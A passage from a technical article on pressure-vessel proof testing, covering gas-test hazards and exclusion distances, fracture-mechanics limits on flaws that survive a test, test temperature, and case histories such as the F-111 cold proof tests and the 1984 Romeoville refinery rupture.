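The lower pressure used with gas also makes the test less demanding. The hoop stress reaches 176 MPa instead of 208 MPa, only 10 per cent above the working stress. The relief valves may allow the pressure to reach 9.7 MPa in a fire, so a vessel tested only at the minimum gas pressure of 8.8 MPa could be exposed to a higher pressure in service.

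ASME makes up for some of this with extra inspection. Before a gas test, the maker must check for cracks along the full length of the welds around openings and of the larger welds that attach other parts to the vessel. During the test, the pressure may rise gradually to half its final value, then in steps of about a tenth of the final value. For the example vessel, the pressure rises to 4.4 MPa and then by about 0.9 MPa at a time. The testers then lower it to 8 MPa for the inspection.

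A gas test is a poor way to find out whether a doubtful weld will hold. SAFTENG's *Technical Analysis* describes a company that used compressed air to check questionable welds on a 335-litre vessel. The vessel exploded and left a technician with life-altering injuries. Jefferson Lab generally prohibits gas tests on brittle materials such as glass, cast iron and PVC.

### How far away people must stand

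ASME's PCC-2 standard, in its 2008 edition, bases the distance for a gas test on the stored energy. People must stay at least 30 m away if the energy is no more than 135.5 MJ, and 60 m away if it is between that and 271 MJ. They must also stay at least as far away as this formula requires:

R = 20 × (TNT)^(1/3)

R is in metres, and TNT is the stored energy converted to kilograms of TNT. For the example vessel, 38 kg gives 67 m, which replaces the 60 m minimum. Because of the cube root, a vessel with eight times the energy needs twice the distance.

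If the site is too small, ASME allows a smaller multiplier and lists the effects of the blast at each level. In the example, the blast could break windows at 67 m, rupture eardrums at 40 m, damage lungs at 20 m, and kill people within about 7 m.

The industrial gases guideline calls these distances conservative. PCC-2 assumes that the equipment shatters, but in trials pipes and vessels tore in a ductile way and released less energy. A tester who relies on the lower energy needs to be sure that the steel will tear in the same way. The Cockenzie drum, which broke during a water test, shows that thick steel with a large crack may not do so.

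Flying pieces can also travel beyond the range of a dangerous blast. *Investigation*, a Michigan fatality report, describes a storage tank that tore from its base while a worker was filling it with compressed air. The worker died, and the tank flew about 150 m, over a fence and a car park and into a road. Barriers can help with both dangers. In *Pneumatic testing procedures*, British Columbia's safety regulator, Technical Safety BC, lets contractors reduce its usual 30 m distance if they build a barrier that can withstand the release or use a purpose-built enclosure.

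Where neither distance nor barriers are practical, PCC-2 allows testers to argue that failure is unlikely enough to accept the risk. Its example is a large stainless steel piping system in which everything except four welds made on site has passed a water test in the workshop. If ultrasonic or X-ray inspection finds no unacceptable flaws in those welds, a gas test of the whole system may be acceptable. The inspection makes a rupture less likely, but it would not make one less violent.

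### Accidents during tests

On 14 October 1991, two workers at the Mohawk Steel Company were using water to test a superheater, the part of a boiler that heats steam further. One noticed a leak near a cap on the end of a manifold, but they could not find its exact position. They raised the pressure to about 2,150 psi (14.8 MPa) while one stood on top of the heater to look for the leak and the other watched the gauge at the cap. Air trapped inside expanded and blew the cap off. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, recorded the accident as *One employee killed, another injured by explosion*. The workers had left air in the system, and they approached a known leak while raising the pressure instead of lowering it.

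In another OSHA case, a millwright was standing beside a flange during the water test of a vessel about 30 m long and 1.5 m across. The gasket failed at 1,275 psi (8.8 MPa), and the escaping air and water struck him in the face and killed him. *Fatality during hydrotest due to non removal of air* (2024) reprints OSHA's summary and, in its title, attributes the death to trapped air. The vessel's shell did not break in either accident. A cap failed in the first and a gasket in the second, and the workers were close enough for the release to hit them.

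Standing near equipment during a water test can be dangerous even when the air has been removed. Compressed water stores little energy, but a narrow jet can concentrate enough of it on one person to kill. In May 1999, a gasket failed during the water test of a cooling coil in Oklahoma, and a jet of water hit a 43-year-old assembly worker in the chest. He died the same day, according to SAFTENG's *Hydrostatic test of a cooling coil for an air-cooled heat exchanger fatality*, which reproduces a state investigation.

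## Calculating the largest flaw that could have survived

A vessel that has held its test pressure cannot contain a crack that would have broken it at that pressure. Engineers use fracture mechanics to calculate the depth of the largest crack that could have survived the test, based on the stress in the wall during the test, the toughness of the metal and the shape of the crack. They usually know the stress quite well and the toughness less well. They have to guess the shape, because no crack has been observed and there may not be one.

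### The bound and the squared ratio

A crack runs when its stress intensity factor K reaches the fracture toughness, which engineers write as K_Ic. If σp is the hoop stress in the test and the vessel survived, every lengthwise crack in it satisfied

Yσp√(πa) < K_Ic

Rearranging this gives a limit on the depth a:

a < (1/π) × (K_Ic / (Yσp))²

The right-hand side is the size of the largest flaw that could have survived the test. Replacing σp with the highest service stress σs gives the critical flaw size in service.

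Suppose the steel of the example vessel has a toughness of 40 MPa√m, a low value that ordinary vessel steel might have when cold. Y is 1.12 for a long, shallow surface crack that runs lengthwise.

| Condition | Pressure | Hoop stress | Crack depth at which the vessel breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 8 MPa | 160 MPa | 15.9 mm |
| Test at 1.3 | 10.4 MPa | 208 MPa | 9.4 mm |
| Test at 1.5 | 12 MPa | 240 MPa | 7.0 mm |

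The worst crack that could remain after a test at 1.3 times the design pressure has to deepen by 6.5 mm before the vessel fails at its design pressure, compared with 8.9 mm after a test at 1.5 times.

Dividing the critical flaw size by the largest surviving flaw cancels the toughness, Y and π, as long as they are the same in the test and in service:

critical flaw / surviving flaw = (σp/σs)² = (proof factor)²

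The ratio is 1.69 for a proof factor of 1.3 and 2.25 for a factor of 1.5. It does not depend on the toughness, but the distance the crack has to grow does. With a toughness of 30 instead of 40, the two depths at a factor of 1.3 are 5.3 and 8.9 mm, so the crack has to grow only 3.6 mm.

A designer can also start from a crack size and calculate the test pressure needed to rule it out. Ruling out long cracks deeper than 5 mm in the example vessel would require a test stress of 285 MPa, which means a pressure of 14.2 MPa and a proof factor of 1.78. AFGROW's *Examples* does the same kind of calculation for a steel vessel with a wall 0.4 inches (10 mm) thick, where ruling out semicircular cracks deeper than half the wall requires a proof stress of about 80 per cent of yield.

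These calculations hold Y constant, but Y rises as a crack deepens because less metal is left to carry the load. They therefore overstate the margin between the largest surviving flaw and the critical flaw. For the example vessel's stresses and wall thickness, a textbook formula for a flat strip with a crack along one face gives a surviving flaw of 7.4 mm and a critical flaw of 10.3 mm, which lowers the ratio of critical to surviving flaw size from 1.69 to 1.40. A closed cylinder prevents most of the bending that a strip undergoes as the crack deepens, so the true figures probably lie between the two calculations.

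At a hole or another place where stress concentrates, Y can instead fall as the crack deepens, because the crack grows away from the most highly stressed metal. In another AFGROW example, a crack starts at the edge of a hole, and raising the proof factor from 1.23 to 1.5 reduces the largest surviving crack from 0.05 to about 0.025 inches (1.3 to 0.6 mm). With a fixed Y, the same increase would have reduced it by only a third.

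### Which toughness to use

Toughness varies within a vessel and between batches of the same steel, so the engineer has to choose a value. The cautious choice is the lowest credible toughness for the service calculation, since this gives the smallest critical flaw, and the highest for the test, because tougher metal lets a larger crack survive. Chell and colleagues recommend these lower and upper bounds, and treat the yield stress the same way, because the tip of a crack may sit in good metal during the test and later grow into poorer metal.

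Suppose the toughness of the example vessel's steel ranges from 40 to 60 MPa√m. Surviving a test at 1.3 times design pressure then guarantees only that no long crack is deeper than 21 mm, but a crack 15.9 mm deep could break the vessel in service. The calculation therefore gives no assurance that the vessel will survive even its first day at design pressure.

When the two toughness values differ, the ratio becomes

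critical flaw / surviving flaw = (proof factor × service toughness / test toughness)²

This ratio exceeds 1 only if the proof factor is greater than the test toughness divided by the service toughness, which here is 60/40, or 1.5. At a proof factor of exactly 1.5, both flaws would be 15.9 mm deep, leaving no room for growth. Restoring the ratio to 1.69 would require a proof factor of 1.95, which means a test pressure of 15.6 MPa and a hoop stress of 78 per cent of yield if the steel yields at 400 MPa.

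Guy and colleagues argued for the Viking tanks that poor metal leaves the ratio unchanged. This therefore holds only if the toughness at the crack tip is the same in service as in the test. Chell and colleagues accept a single toughness value for both calculations if the analyst can show that the properties vary little where the crack would grow. This is hard to show at a weld, where the weld metal, the plate and the strip of plate altered by the heat of welding lie within a few millimetres of each other. A cautious analyst uses the highest toughness of the weld and the plate for the test and the lowest for service, which can use up most of the margin.

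The US military's guide for aircraft structures, JSSG-2006, requires the cautious value. According to AFGROW, it sets the assumed starting flaw at the critical size for the proof stress and temperature, using an upper-bound toughness that the buyer has approved. But engineers have no agreed list of upper bounds. MIL-HDBK-5G, the standard American handbook of aerospace metals, gives the average, spread, minimum and maximum of each alloy's toughness results, but warns that these are statistically less reliable than its strength figures. AFGROW suggests that the designer and the buyer agree on a statistical limit, such as a value that few specimens would exceed.

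Laboratory practice also tends to give low toughness values. Engineers designed the standard tests for judging cracks in service, where a low value is safe, and Chell and colleagues found no guidance on measuring high values. They add that the compact specimens used for most published data often show less resistance to tearing than a surface crack in tension, the kind a vessel is likely to have. An engineer who uses the published figure in the proof test calculation may therefore underestimate the size of the largest flaw that could have survived. Specimens that matched the thickness and loading of the real wall would give a better figure, but the standards would probably class the results as invalid.

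Apparent toughness can change even in uniform steel. Many natural flaws have a rounded tip, which spreads the stress, and the apparent toughness rises roughly with the square root of the tip's radius. A flaw may pass the test because it is blunt, and fatigue may then sharpen it. If this lowers the apparent toughness from 60 to 40, the example vessel could leave the test with a flaw 21 mm deep and then break in service, where any sharp crack deeper than 15.9 mm will run.

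### Depth, length and direction

The limit of 9.4 mm applies only to long cracks, and a shorter crack has to be deeper before it runs. Analysts usually treat a surface crack as half an ellipse. Chell and colleagues give a typical range of 0.1 to 1 for the depth divided by half the surface length, where 1 is a semicircle. For the example vessel tested at 1.3, with a toughness of 40 throughout, the standard shape correction gives these results:

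| Depth ÷ half-length | Y | Largest surviving depth | Surface length of that crack | Critical depth in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (very long) | 1.12 | 9.4 mm | Very long | 15.9 mm |
| 0.2 | 1.07 | 10 mm | 100 mm | 17 mm |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 14 mm | 55 mm | 23 mm |
| 1 (semicircle) | 0.71 | 23 mm | 46 mm | 39 mm |

The larger depths are overestimates because the calculation leaves out the rise in Y as a crack approaches the far side of the wall. Even so, a semicircular crack more than twice as deep as the headline figure could survive the test.

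The test therefore gives a curve of the combinations of crack depth and length that would just have survived. The service load gives a second curve, of those that would just cause failure. Because a crack may change shape as it grows, the analyst has to follow several cracks from the first curve and use the one that reaches the second soonest.

Real flaws are rarely elliptical. ASME's Section XI, the code for inspecting nuclear plant, has rules for replacing irregular flaws and clusters with a simple crack that is at least as severe. This is cautious when calculating the critical flaw but not when calculating the largest flaw that could have survived, because an irregular flaw may survive a test in which the simple crack would have broken the vessel. According to Chell and colleagues, neighbouring cracks raise each other's K by less than 10 per cent if the gap between them is larger than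 the bigger crack. Closer cracks can weaken the wall significantly.

The largest flaw that could survive also depends on the crack's direction. A crack running around the circumference of the example vessel is loaded only by the axial stress, which is 104 MPa in the test, half the hoop stress of 208 MPa. Halving the stress quadruples the permissible depth, so a long circumferential crack could be about 38 mm deep and still pass. Such a crack would be tolerable in service if pressure were the only load, because the service stress on it is also half as large and the calculated critical depth exceeds the wall thickness.

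Pressure may not be the only load, however. If connected pipework bends the vessel in service and raises the stress along its length to 120 MPa, the critical depth for a circumferential crack is 28 mm. The test reached only 104 MPa in that direction, so a crack 38 mm deep could have survived it and would break the vessel in service. The proof factor is 1.3 for pressure, but the effective factor for this crack is 104/120, or 0.87.

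Heating can have the same effect. Some components are most likely to fail during start-up, when uneven heating stresses them, and a test with cold water does not reproduce that stress. Chell and colleagues propose comparing the crack's driving force in the test and in service, rather than the two pressures. They concede that a single comparison could not describe a complicated component whose stresses and metals vary from place to place. Where the test cannot reproduce the worst stress, they recommend finding the flaw size by inspection.

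American standards for spacecraft pressure vessels begin with inspection. Raju, Dawicke and Hampton explain in *Some Observations on Damage Tolerance Analyses in Pressure Vessels* that the designer assumes a crack of the smallest size an inspector can reliably detect and places it at the worst location, perpendicular to the largest tensile stress. This assumption is conservative about both the direction and the size of the crack, whereas a proof test provides little information about cracks that its load does not pull open.

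### Tough and ductile metals

Many pressure vessel steels are far tougher than 40 MPa√m when warm. With a toughness of 200 MPa√m, the formula gives a largest surviving flaw of about 235 mm and a critical flaw of about 400 mm. Both exceed the example vessel's 50 mm wall thickness, so neither is a possible crack size, and by this calculation the test rules out almost no flaws.

A very deep crack would still break the vessel, but in another way. The metal left behind the crack would stretch until it could no longer carry the load, a failure that engineers call plastic collapse. For a long crack of depth a in a wall of thickness t, a simple estimate balances the force in the whole wall against the strength of what remains:

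σt = σf(t − a)

Here σf is the flow stress, the average of the yield strength and the tensile strength. If these are 400 and 550 MPa for the example vessel, the flow stress is 475 MPa. A test at 1.3 times design pressure breaks the vessel if a long crack is deeper than about 28 mm. At design pressure, the limit is about 33 mm. The tough vessel could therefore pass its test with a crack more than halfway through its wall.

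The ratio between these two depths is only 1.18, compared with 1.69 for the brittle vessel. The permissible depth varies with the inverse square of the stress in brittle fracture, whereas in plastic collapse the strength of the remaining metal falls in proportion to its thickness. A vessel that fails by plastic collapse can therefore survive even a high test pressure with a crack nearly as deep as the critical one.

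The tougher vessel is safer, since it takes a crack about 33 mm deep to break it in service rather than 15.9 mm, but passing the test reveals less about its flaws. Chell and colleagues conclude that the best candidates for proof testing are structures that tolerate cracks badly. Passing also reveals less when the wall is thin, because a crack in it cannot be deep enough to build up a high K, so the wall collapses before the crack runs.

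Davis and colleagues calculated how serious this is for the thin tubes that carry propellant and air in spacecraft. They ran more than 400 combinations each for an aluminium and a titanium alloy to see whether a single pressure cycle would make the tube fail. The walls were less than 0.4 mm thick, and the flaws reached 50, 69 or 99 per cent of the way through. None of the semicircular flaws caused a fracture. The tubes failed only when the pressure was high enough to overstress the metal. For aluminium, that pressure was almost the same whether the flaw went halfway through the wall or nearly all the way.

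A tester who saw such a tube survive would learn nothing about the flaw's depth. The test gave somewhat better results for long flaws, especially in titanium and in small tubes with relatively thick walls. Davis and colleagues did the whole study by computer calculation and had not yet checked it against laboratory tests.

Even before collapse takes over, yielding at the crack tip makes a crack behave as if it were deeper than it is. For the example vessel at a toughness of 40, the usual correction is about half a millimetre. The correction grows with the square of the toughness, so at 200 it is about 13 mm, a quarter of the wall thickness. When the correction is that large, an engineer has to replace K with the J-integral, a measure of crack loading that remains usable when the metal yields.

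According to AFGROW, the uncorrected formula is safe for a proof test because it overestimates the size of the crack that could survive. But the formula also overestimates the critical flaw size in service, which is unsafe. *Proof-Test-Based Life Prediction of High-Toughness Pressure Vessels* reports an experiment that contradicts AFGROW's claim about the proof test. Engineers tested two tough steel pipes with long circumferential cracks right through the wall. One broke in the hydrostatic test and the other under repeated tension afterwards. A plastic collapse calculation using the measured flow stress accurately predicted the screened crack size, while the elastic formula underestimated it.

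One possible explanation is that the toughness value in the calculation marked the start of tearing, and the metal kept resisting further tearing after that. Two specimens are too few to settle the question, but they show that the elastic formula is not always conservative.

Tearing further complicates the limit. A crack that starts to grow in a brittle metal does not stop, but one in a ductile metal can grow a little and then stop, because the metal's resistance rises as the crack tears. The crack grows unstably only when the load on it equals the metal's resistance and would rise at least as fast as that resistance with further growth. A crack may therefore deepen during the test and still survive it, so the analyst has to use the final depth as the starting point for service.

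*Proof test criteria for thin walled pressure vessels* reports that cracks in aluminium specimens 3 to 10 mm thick grew significantly under rising load before the specimens failed. The tests were run at room temperature and at the temperatures of liquid nitrogen and liquid hydrogen. Growth began earlier and went further in weld metal than in plate. A companion paper, also called *Proof test criteria for thin walled pressure vessels*, notes that results vary significantly even under careful laboratory procedures. An engineer estimating how far a hidden crack grew in a real weld can expect at least as much uncertainty.

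### Certain limits or changed odds

The calculations so far are deterministic. They use one value for each quantity and give one crack size above which no crack could have survived the test. To make that limit safe, the analyst has to assume that the same piece of steel was as tough as possible during the test and as brittle as possible afterwards. The analyst may also have to treat an irregular flaw as irregular for the test but as a flat, sharp crack for service. Each assumption is cautious, but a real vessel is unlikely to meet all of them at once.

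They can also make the calculated surviving flaw larger than the critical flaw. The analysis then gives the test no credit, even though some cracked vessels would have broken in it. According to Chell and colleagues, many reviewers of the deterministic logic found it unsatisfactory. They prefer a probabilistic analysis, which estimates how much passing the test lowers the chance of failure in service.

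In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 copies of the example vessel, ten contain a long crack 18 mm deep. The steel at the crack tip has a toughness of 40 MPa√m in five of the ten and 60 MPa√m in the other five. At 10.4 MPa, K at the crack tip is about 55 MPa√m, so the five vessels with the lower toughness break in the test and the other five pass.

At design pressure, K is about 43, so without the test the five brittle vessels would have broken in service. If one of the tough vessels would also have broken, after its crack grew into a brittle patch, the test has reduced failures in service from six to one. The deterministic calculation for the same vessels gives a surviving flaw of 21 mm, which is larger than the critical flaw of 15.9 mm, so it shows no benefit from the test.

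The probabilistic reading fits the physical effect of the test, which removes some bad vessels from a population. It also makes clear that a vessel that passes can still fail. A higher test pressure breaks more vessels in the test and leaves fewer to fail in service, and a designer can use this reading to weigh those outcomes when choosing the pressure. It can also show which uncertainties matter most, so that engineers do not spend months refining a number that barely affects the answer.

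Its weakness is that it needs data on the number of cracked vessels, the depth of the cracks and the spread of toughness, all of which were assumed in the example. If only five vessels in 1,000 had cracks, failures would halve both with and without the test, so the sixfold improvement would remain. But if the cracks were 10 mm deep instead of 18 mm, K in the test would be about 41 and the test would only just break the brittle vessels, while at 9 mm it would break none of them.

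When Chell and colleagues wrote in 1994, databases of aerospace materials contained little information about the distributions that a full probabilistic analysis needs. They thought such an analysis was not yet feasible, though simplified versions could still give useful results. Someone also has to decide what chance of failure is acceptable, because fracture mechanics cannot determine that. Probabilistic analysis is more consistent than deterministic analysis, but its accuracy depends on how well the analyst knows what flaws manufacturing leaves in the vessel.

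### What the test still catches

The test exposes gross defects even in tough vessels, so engineers who defend its use there do not need it to find small cracks. If a welder had filled only 20 mm of a lengthwise seam in the example vessel's 50 mm wall, the stress in that weld would reach 520 MPa at the test pressure. Even the tough steel would fail, because this is above its flow stress. Chell and colleagues add that the test shows whether the seals work. Engineers can use the test for either purpose without estimating the largest surviving flaw.

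Engineers can also use the test to check the stress analysis that every flaw calculation depends on. If the calculated stress at some point in the wall is 208 MPa but the true stress is only 189 MPa, the largest flaw that could have survived there is 11.4 mm deep instead of 9.4 mm. Engineers can glue strain gauges to the vessel and compare the measured stretch with the prediction, which for the plain cylinder is about 0.09 per cent around the circumference. The comparison is more useful near nozzles and changes of thickness, where the simple formula for hoop stress does not apply.

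Chell and colleagues see no alternative to a proof test, whatever its cost and practical difficulties, when a failure in service would be intolerable and no reliable inspection exists.

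## Choosing the test temperature

Ferritic steel is tougher when warm, so the water temperature determines how small a crack the test can find. A cold test breaks vessels with smaller cracks, but it may break one that would have been safe at its working temperature. Warmer water makes a break less likely, but a vessel can then pass with cracks that could become dangerous when the steel is cold.

Suppose the example vessel's steel has a toughness of 40 MPa√m when cold and 200 MPa√m when warm. The depths below are for a long lengthwise crack, calculated with the flaw formula for cold steel and the plastic collapse estimate for warm steel.

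| Steel | Deepest crack that passes the test at 10.4 MPa | Depth that breaks the vessel at 8 MPa |
|---|---|---|
| Cold (40 MPa√m) | 9.4 mm | 15.9 mm |
| Warm (200 MPa√m) | 28 mm | 33 mm |

A vessel with a crack 25 mm deep passes the test if the water is warm, but any crack deeper than 15.9 mm breaks the vessel if operators later bring it to design pressure while the steel is still cold. The crack-depth limit from the warm test therefore gives no assurance about a cold start, although this comparison leaves out warm prestress, which raises the load a cracked part can later bear when cold.

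A cold test followed by warm service gives the widest margin. The deepest crack that survives the test has to grow from 9.4 to 33 mm to cause failure in service, a factor of 3.5, compared with 1.2 if the steel is warm both times. But the cold test also breaks a vessel with a 12 mm crack, which would have to grow almost three times as deep to break it at its working temperature. An inspector might have found that crack and had it repaired, whereas a brittle fracture usually destroys the vessel.

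Cooling can also replace extra pressure when the metal is fairly brittle even in service. AFGROW recommends this for materials whose toughness falls in the cold. If the example vessel has a toughness of 40 in service, cooling it to a toughness of 30 for a test at 1.3 times the design pressure raises the ratio of critical to surviving flaw size from 1.69 to 3.0. Without cooling, the same ratio would require a test pressure of 13.9 MPa.

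Operators can reduce the danger of a cold start by keeping the pressure low until the steel has warmed up. The deepest crack that could pass the warm test is 28 mm. For that crack in cold steel, the flaw formula gives a pressure limit of 6.0 MPa if Y stays at 1.12, but the formula for a flat strip gives only 1.9 MPa. A cautious operator would use the lower limit.

### The rule for the metal temperature

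In paragraph UG-99, ASME recommends that the metal be at least 17 °C (30 °F) above the minimum design metal temperature, the lowest temperature at which the vessel may carry its full pressure. The metal need not be warmer than 48 °C. In UG-100, ASME requires the same 17 °C margin for tests with gas, where a rupture is far more violent.

Testers choose the temperature to avoid brittle fracture. The stress intensity K at any crack is about 30 per cent higher in the test than at the working pressure, and the test may be the first time the welds have carried a serious load. Steel that is just tough enough for service at the vessel's minimum operating temperature might break under the test pressure at that temperature.

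If the example vessel has a minimum design metal temperature of 10 °C, the testers should warm the metal to at least 27 °C. Heating the 10 tonnes of water and 8 tonnes of steel from 8 °C takes about 240 kilowatt-hours, ignoring losses, which costs much less than a new vessel.

The same margin makes the test weaker evidence about cracks. If 17 degrees of warming raises the toughness by 30 per cent, which is realistic where toughness rises steeply with temperature, the increase cancels the proof factor of 1.3.

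ASME relies on the choice of steel to protect vessels in the cold. Yukawa (1990), in *Guidelines for Pressure Vessel Safety Assessment*, describes stricter toughness rules that ASME added to Section VIII, Division 1 in 1987. They exempt some groups of steels from impact testing, depending on thickness, and require a Charpy test for the others, in which a swinging pendulum breaks a small notched bar. The energy the bar absorbs indicates how tough the steel is. Yukawa also writes that passing the hydrostatic test indicates the absence of a serious defect or crack, but this is true only of cracks that are serious at the test temperature.

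### Brittle fractures during water tests

In December 1965, the British manufacturer John Thompson was testing an ammonia converter at its works in Wolverhampton. According to *John Thompson pressure vessel*, by TWI, the welding institute that investigated the failure, the vessel was 18.2 m long and weighed 167 tonnes. Its shell had an internal diameter of 1.7 m and was 150 mm thick. The design pressure was 35 MPa at 120 °C, and the vessel was to be tested at 48 MPa, a proof factor of 1.37, at no less than 7 °C.

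The bolted joint at one end kept leaking, so the testers pressurised the vessel several times. It broke the first time they reached 34 MPa, just below the design pressure, with the air and water below 10 °C. The fracture threw out four large pieces, and one of about 2 tonnes went through the workshop wall and landed 46 m away. One person suffered a minor injury.

A large vessel tested at high pressure can therefore throw fragments even when it is filled with water. By the formula for compressed liquid, the water in this vessel stored roughly 10 MJ, about forty times as much as in the test of the example vessel. Throwing 2 tonnes 46 m takes at least 0.45 MJ, so a small part of the stored energy was enough.

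The investigators traced the fracture to two small cracks beside the weld that joined the forged end to the shell. The cracks lay about 15 mm below the outer surface, where the forging contained local concentrations of carbon and alloying elements. Hydrogen from welding had probably caused the cracks. The welders had stopped heating the joint as soon as they finished welding, which left the hydrogen little chance to escape.

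The cracks then spread into weld metal that was brittle because the furnace had not been hot enough. The specification called for heat treatment at 620 to 660 °C for six hours, but the investigators estimated that the weld had reached only 520 to 610 °C. The weld metal should have absorbed 38 joules in a Charpy test at 20 °C, but specimens tested at 7 °C absorbed only 12 to 25. The poor heat treatment had also left stresses in the metal, which helped the cracks start at a fairly low pressure. The forging and the shell plates met their toughness requirements but were not tough enough to stop a running crack as large as the weld.

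The investigators also gave pieces of the weld the correct heat treatment and tested them again. The treatment made the metal much tougher, but only at 20 °C and above. Even a properly treated weld would therefore have been brittle in water below 10 °C, so the 7 °C minimum in the test specification gave no protection.

The test found cracks and a bad weld, but it does not show that the vessel would have broken in service. The converter was due to work at up to 120 °C, where its steel would have been tougher, and nobody can say how long the cracks would have stayed harmless. The investigation report recommended that makers of thick vessels in high-strength steel use fracture mechanics to set acceptance limits and do pressure tests above the transition temperature. TWI's *The 50-year view of fracture* (2015) notes that there was no standard test for fracture toughness in 1965, but that the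 manufacturer could have used Charpy tests and controlled the heat treatment better.

An earlier British failure also involved cold water. On 12 February 1952, a welded oil storage tank 42 m in diameter collapsed at Fawley in Hampshire during a test with water at 4 °C. TWI's *Fawley crude oil storage tank* attributes the brittle fracture to a small defect at a repair weld, which had probably embrittled the steel around it. The testers had already stopped the test once, when a vertical crack 0.6 m long appeared.

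The Cockenzie drum broke during its last hydrostatic test, with the water at about 8 °C. Thomson believes that if the drum had survived, it would have exploded in service some time later. This is less certain than he suggests, because steam at the drum's working pressure is at roughly 360 °C, far above the temperature range in which such steel is brittle. The crack would have been most dangerous if it grew, or if operators pressurised the drum while it was cold.

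### The cold proof test of the F-111

The US Air Force chose a cold test for the F-111, a strike aircraft whose wings swing backward in flight. The parts that carry the wing loads into the fuselage are made of a very strong steel, D6ac. Its heat treatment was hard to control. *Review of F-111 Structural Materials* (Mills, Clark and colleagues, 2001) reports that the steel's toughness varied by a factor of three.

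On 22 December 1969, an F-111 with about 105 flying hours lost its left wing as it pulled up from a firing run in Nevada. The lower plate of the wing pivot fitting was 7.26 mm thick and contained a manufacturing flaw 5.72 mm deep, which fatigue had deepened by 0.44 mm when the plate broke. If Y stays constant, a test load 4 per cent above the load in that manoeuvre would have broken the fitting before the aircraft entered service. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because Y rises steeply with depth for such a deep crack.

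The Air Force grounded the fleet and released aircraft only after inspection and a proof test at −40 °C. The test rig bent the wings with 2.4 times the level-flight load downward and 7.33 times upward (−2.4 g and +7.33 g). The cold reduced the steel's toughness, so a part that survived was very unlikely to break at the same load in warmer conditions. Engineers set the time between tests from the calculated safe life. According to AFGROW, the interval was 1,000 flight hours, and the Air Force adopted such tests because other methods could not reliably find cracks close to the critical size.

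Parts of eleven aircraft, some of them Australian, failed in these tests between 1970 and 1991. The carry-through box listed in the table is the structure that joins the two wings.

| Year | Part that failed | Origin of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Tail pivot shaft | Area with faulty heat treatment |
| 1971 | Carry-through box, lower plate | Stress corrosion at a bolt hole |
| 1973 | Tail pivot fitting | Fold in the surface left by hammering |
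| 1978 | Carry-through box, upper plate | Fatigue at a hole damaged by a broken drill bit |
| 1981 | Wing pivot fitting, upper plate | Fatigue at the end of a stiffener |
| 1982 | Wing pivot fitting, upper plate | Crack that grew under upward wing loads |
| 1987 | Tail pivot fitting | Area just outside the zone that inspectors checked |
| 1988 | Tail pivot fitting | Stress corrosion at a tooling hole |
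| 1988 | Carry-through box, upper plate | Fatigue at a sealant hole |
| 1991 | Tail pivot fitting | Fatigue at a tooling hole |
| 1991 | Carry-through box | Fatigue where a bolt head had damaged a stiffener |

The 1971 box broke at 57.5 per cent of the maximum test load, equivalent to about 4.2 g. Inspectors had found the crack in the 1988 box beforehand, but the record was lost through an administrative error and nobody repaired the crack. They had also examined the tooling hole that failed in 1991, but machining marks hid the crack.

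Mills and colleagues think some of the test failures prevented almost certain disasters in the air. They report no further structural failures in flight after the recovery measures, which included better inspection and other work as well as the test. But some of the parts that failed at −40 °C might have lasted longer in warmer flight, and the test may have helped cause the 1981 failure. High upward loads squeeze the upper plate of the wing fitting until it yields, and when the load comes off, the yielded metal remains in tension and can crack. In *Strain Surveys of Fuel Flow Vent Hole Number 13*, Watters measured strains in a full-size wing and found extensive yielding under the proof loads at two places where cracks had also appeared in service.

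The cold test was expensive. FlightGlobal's *F-111 load testing* put the cost of a planned Australian test facility at $15 million. One of the aircraft that failed in 1991 was a total loss, according to ASN's *Wikibase Occurrence # 217639*, which is based on unofficial sources. But nobody was aboard, and a wing breaking in flight would probably have killed the crew.

That helps explain why the Air Force chose a cold test and ASME a warm one. The F-111's steel could fail from cracks a few millimetres deep that inspectors often missed, so the Air Force accepted losing some aircraft on the ground. The owner of an ordinary steel vessel can choose a tougher steel and warm the vessel before pressurising it, and has less reason to risk a brittle fracture in the test.

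### Loads that a pressure test leaves out

Even a test at the right temperature does not reproduce thermal stress, which can be severe if cold liquid suddenly touches a hot vessel. The hot metal behind the cooled surface keeps it from shrinking freely, which puts the surface in tension. In steel, this tension can reach about 3.5 MPa for each degree of sudden cooling. A drop of 50 degrees could therefore add almost 180 MPa at the inner surface of the example vessel, more than the 160 MPa hoop stress at design pressure. The thermal stress decreases deeper in the wall, so it mainly makes shallow cracks more dangerous.

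Sudden cooling may have contributed to the Sultana disaster. Thomson relates that the official inquiry blamed the combination of a badly patched boiler, low water and the rolling of the overloaded ship. As the ship rolled, water drained away from parts of the boiler, which overheated, and then cooled them suddenly when it washed back. A cold-water pressure test could have shown whether the patch held, but it could not have reproduced the strains from this heating and cooling.

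Connected pipework, wind and earthquakes can load a vessel in ways that internal pressure does not. Proof tests of the F-111 aircraft faced a similar problem, although the loads came from the wings instead of pressure. The first cold tests held the wings at a sweep angle of 56 degrees. From 1973, testers repeated the upward load at 26 degrees because this stressed the lower plate of the carry-through box more severely. From 1986, after failures in the upper plates of the wing fittings, they also applied −3.0 g at 26 degrees. Passing the test at the original two loads did not show that an aircraft could carry the later ones.

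The steel may also become more brittle after the test. Neutrons gradually embrittle the wall of a reactor vessel, which was one of the concerns about the Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2. Hydrogen can have a similar effect on a refinery vessel.

### The Romeoville rupture

On 23 July 1984, a pressure vessel broke at Union Oil's refinery near Romeoville, Illinois. The escaping propane and butane exploded, and 17 people died. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, investigated for OSHA and published its findings in *Examination of a Pressure Vessel That Ruptured at the Chicago Refinery* (McHenry, Shives and colleagues, 1986).

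The vessel was a tower 18.8 m high and 2.6 m across, with a steel wall 25 mm thick. It removed hydrogen sulphide from liquid propane and butane using a solution of an amine, a compound that absorbs acid gases. Its design pressure was 1.6 MPa, and it normally ran at 1.4 MPa and 38 °C. It entered service in 1970, and inspectors examined it every two years.

Hydrogen from the hydrogen sulphide entered the steel and formed blisters, so in 1974 the owner replaced a ring of the wall on site. The repair welding left hard strips of metal beside the joints that ran around the tower. In later service, cracks started in these strips at the inner surface. They went straight through the first 1 to 2 mm, then zigzagged into the softer steel as hydrogen collected under pressure inside the metal and split it.

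One crack grew to about 800 mm long and more than 90 per cent of the way through the wall. The remaining thin layer of steel tore and let gas escape. About fifteen minutes after a worker reported the leak, the tower broke in two and its upper 14 m flew almost a kilometre.

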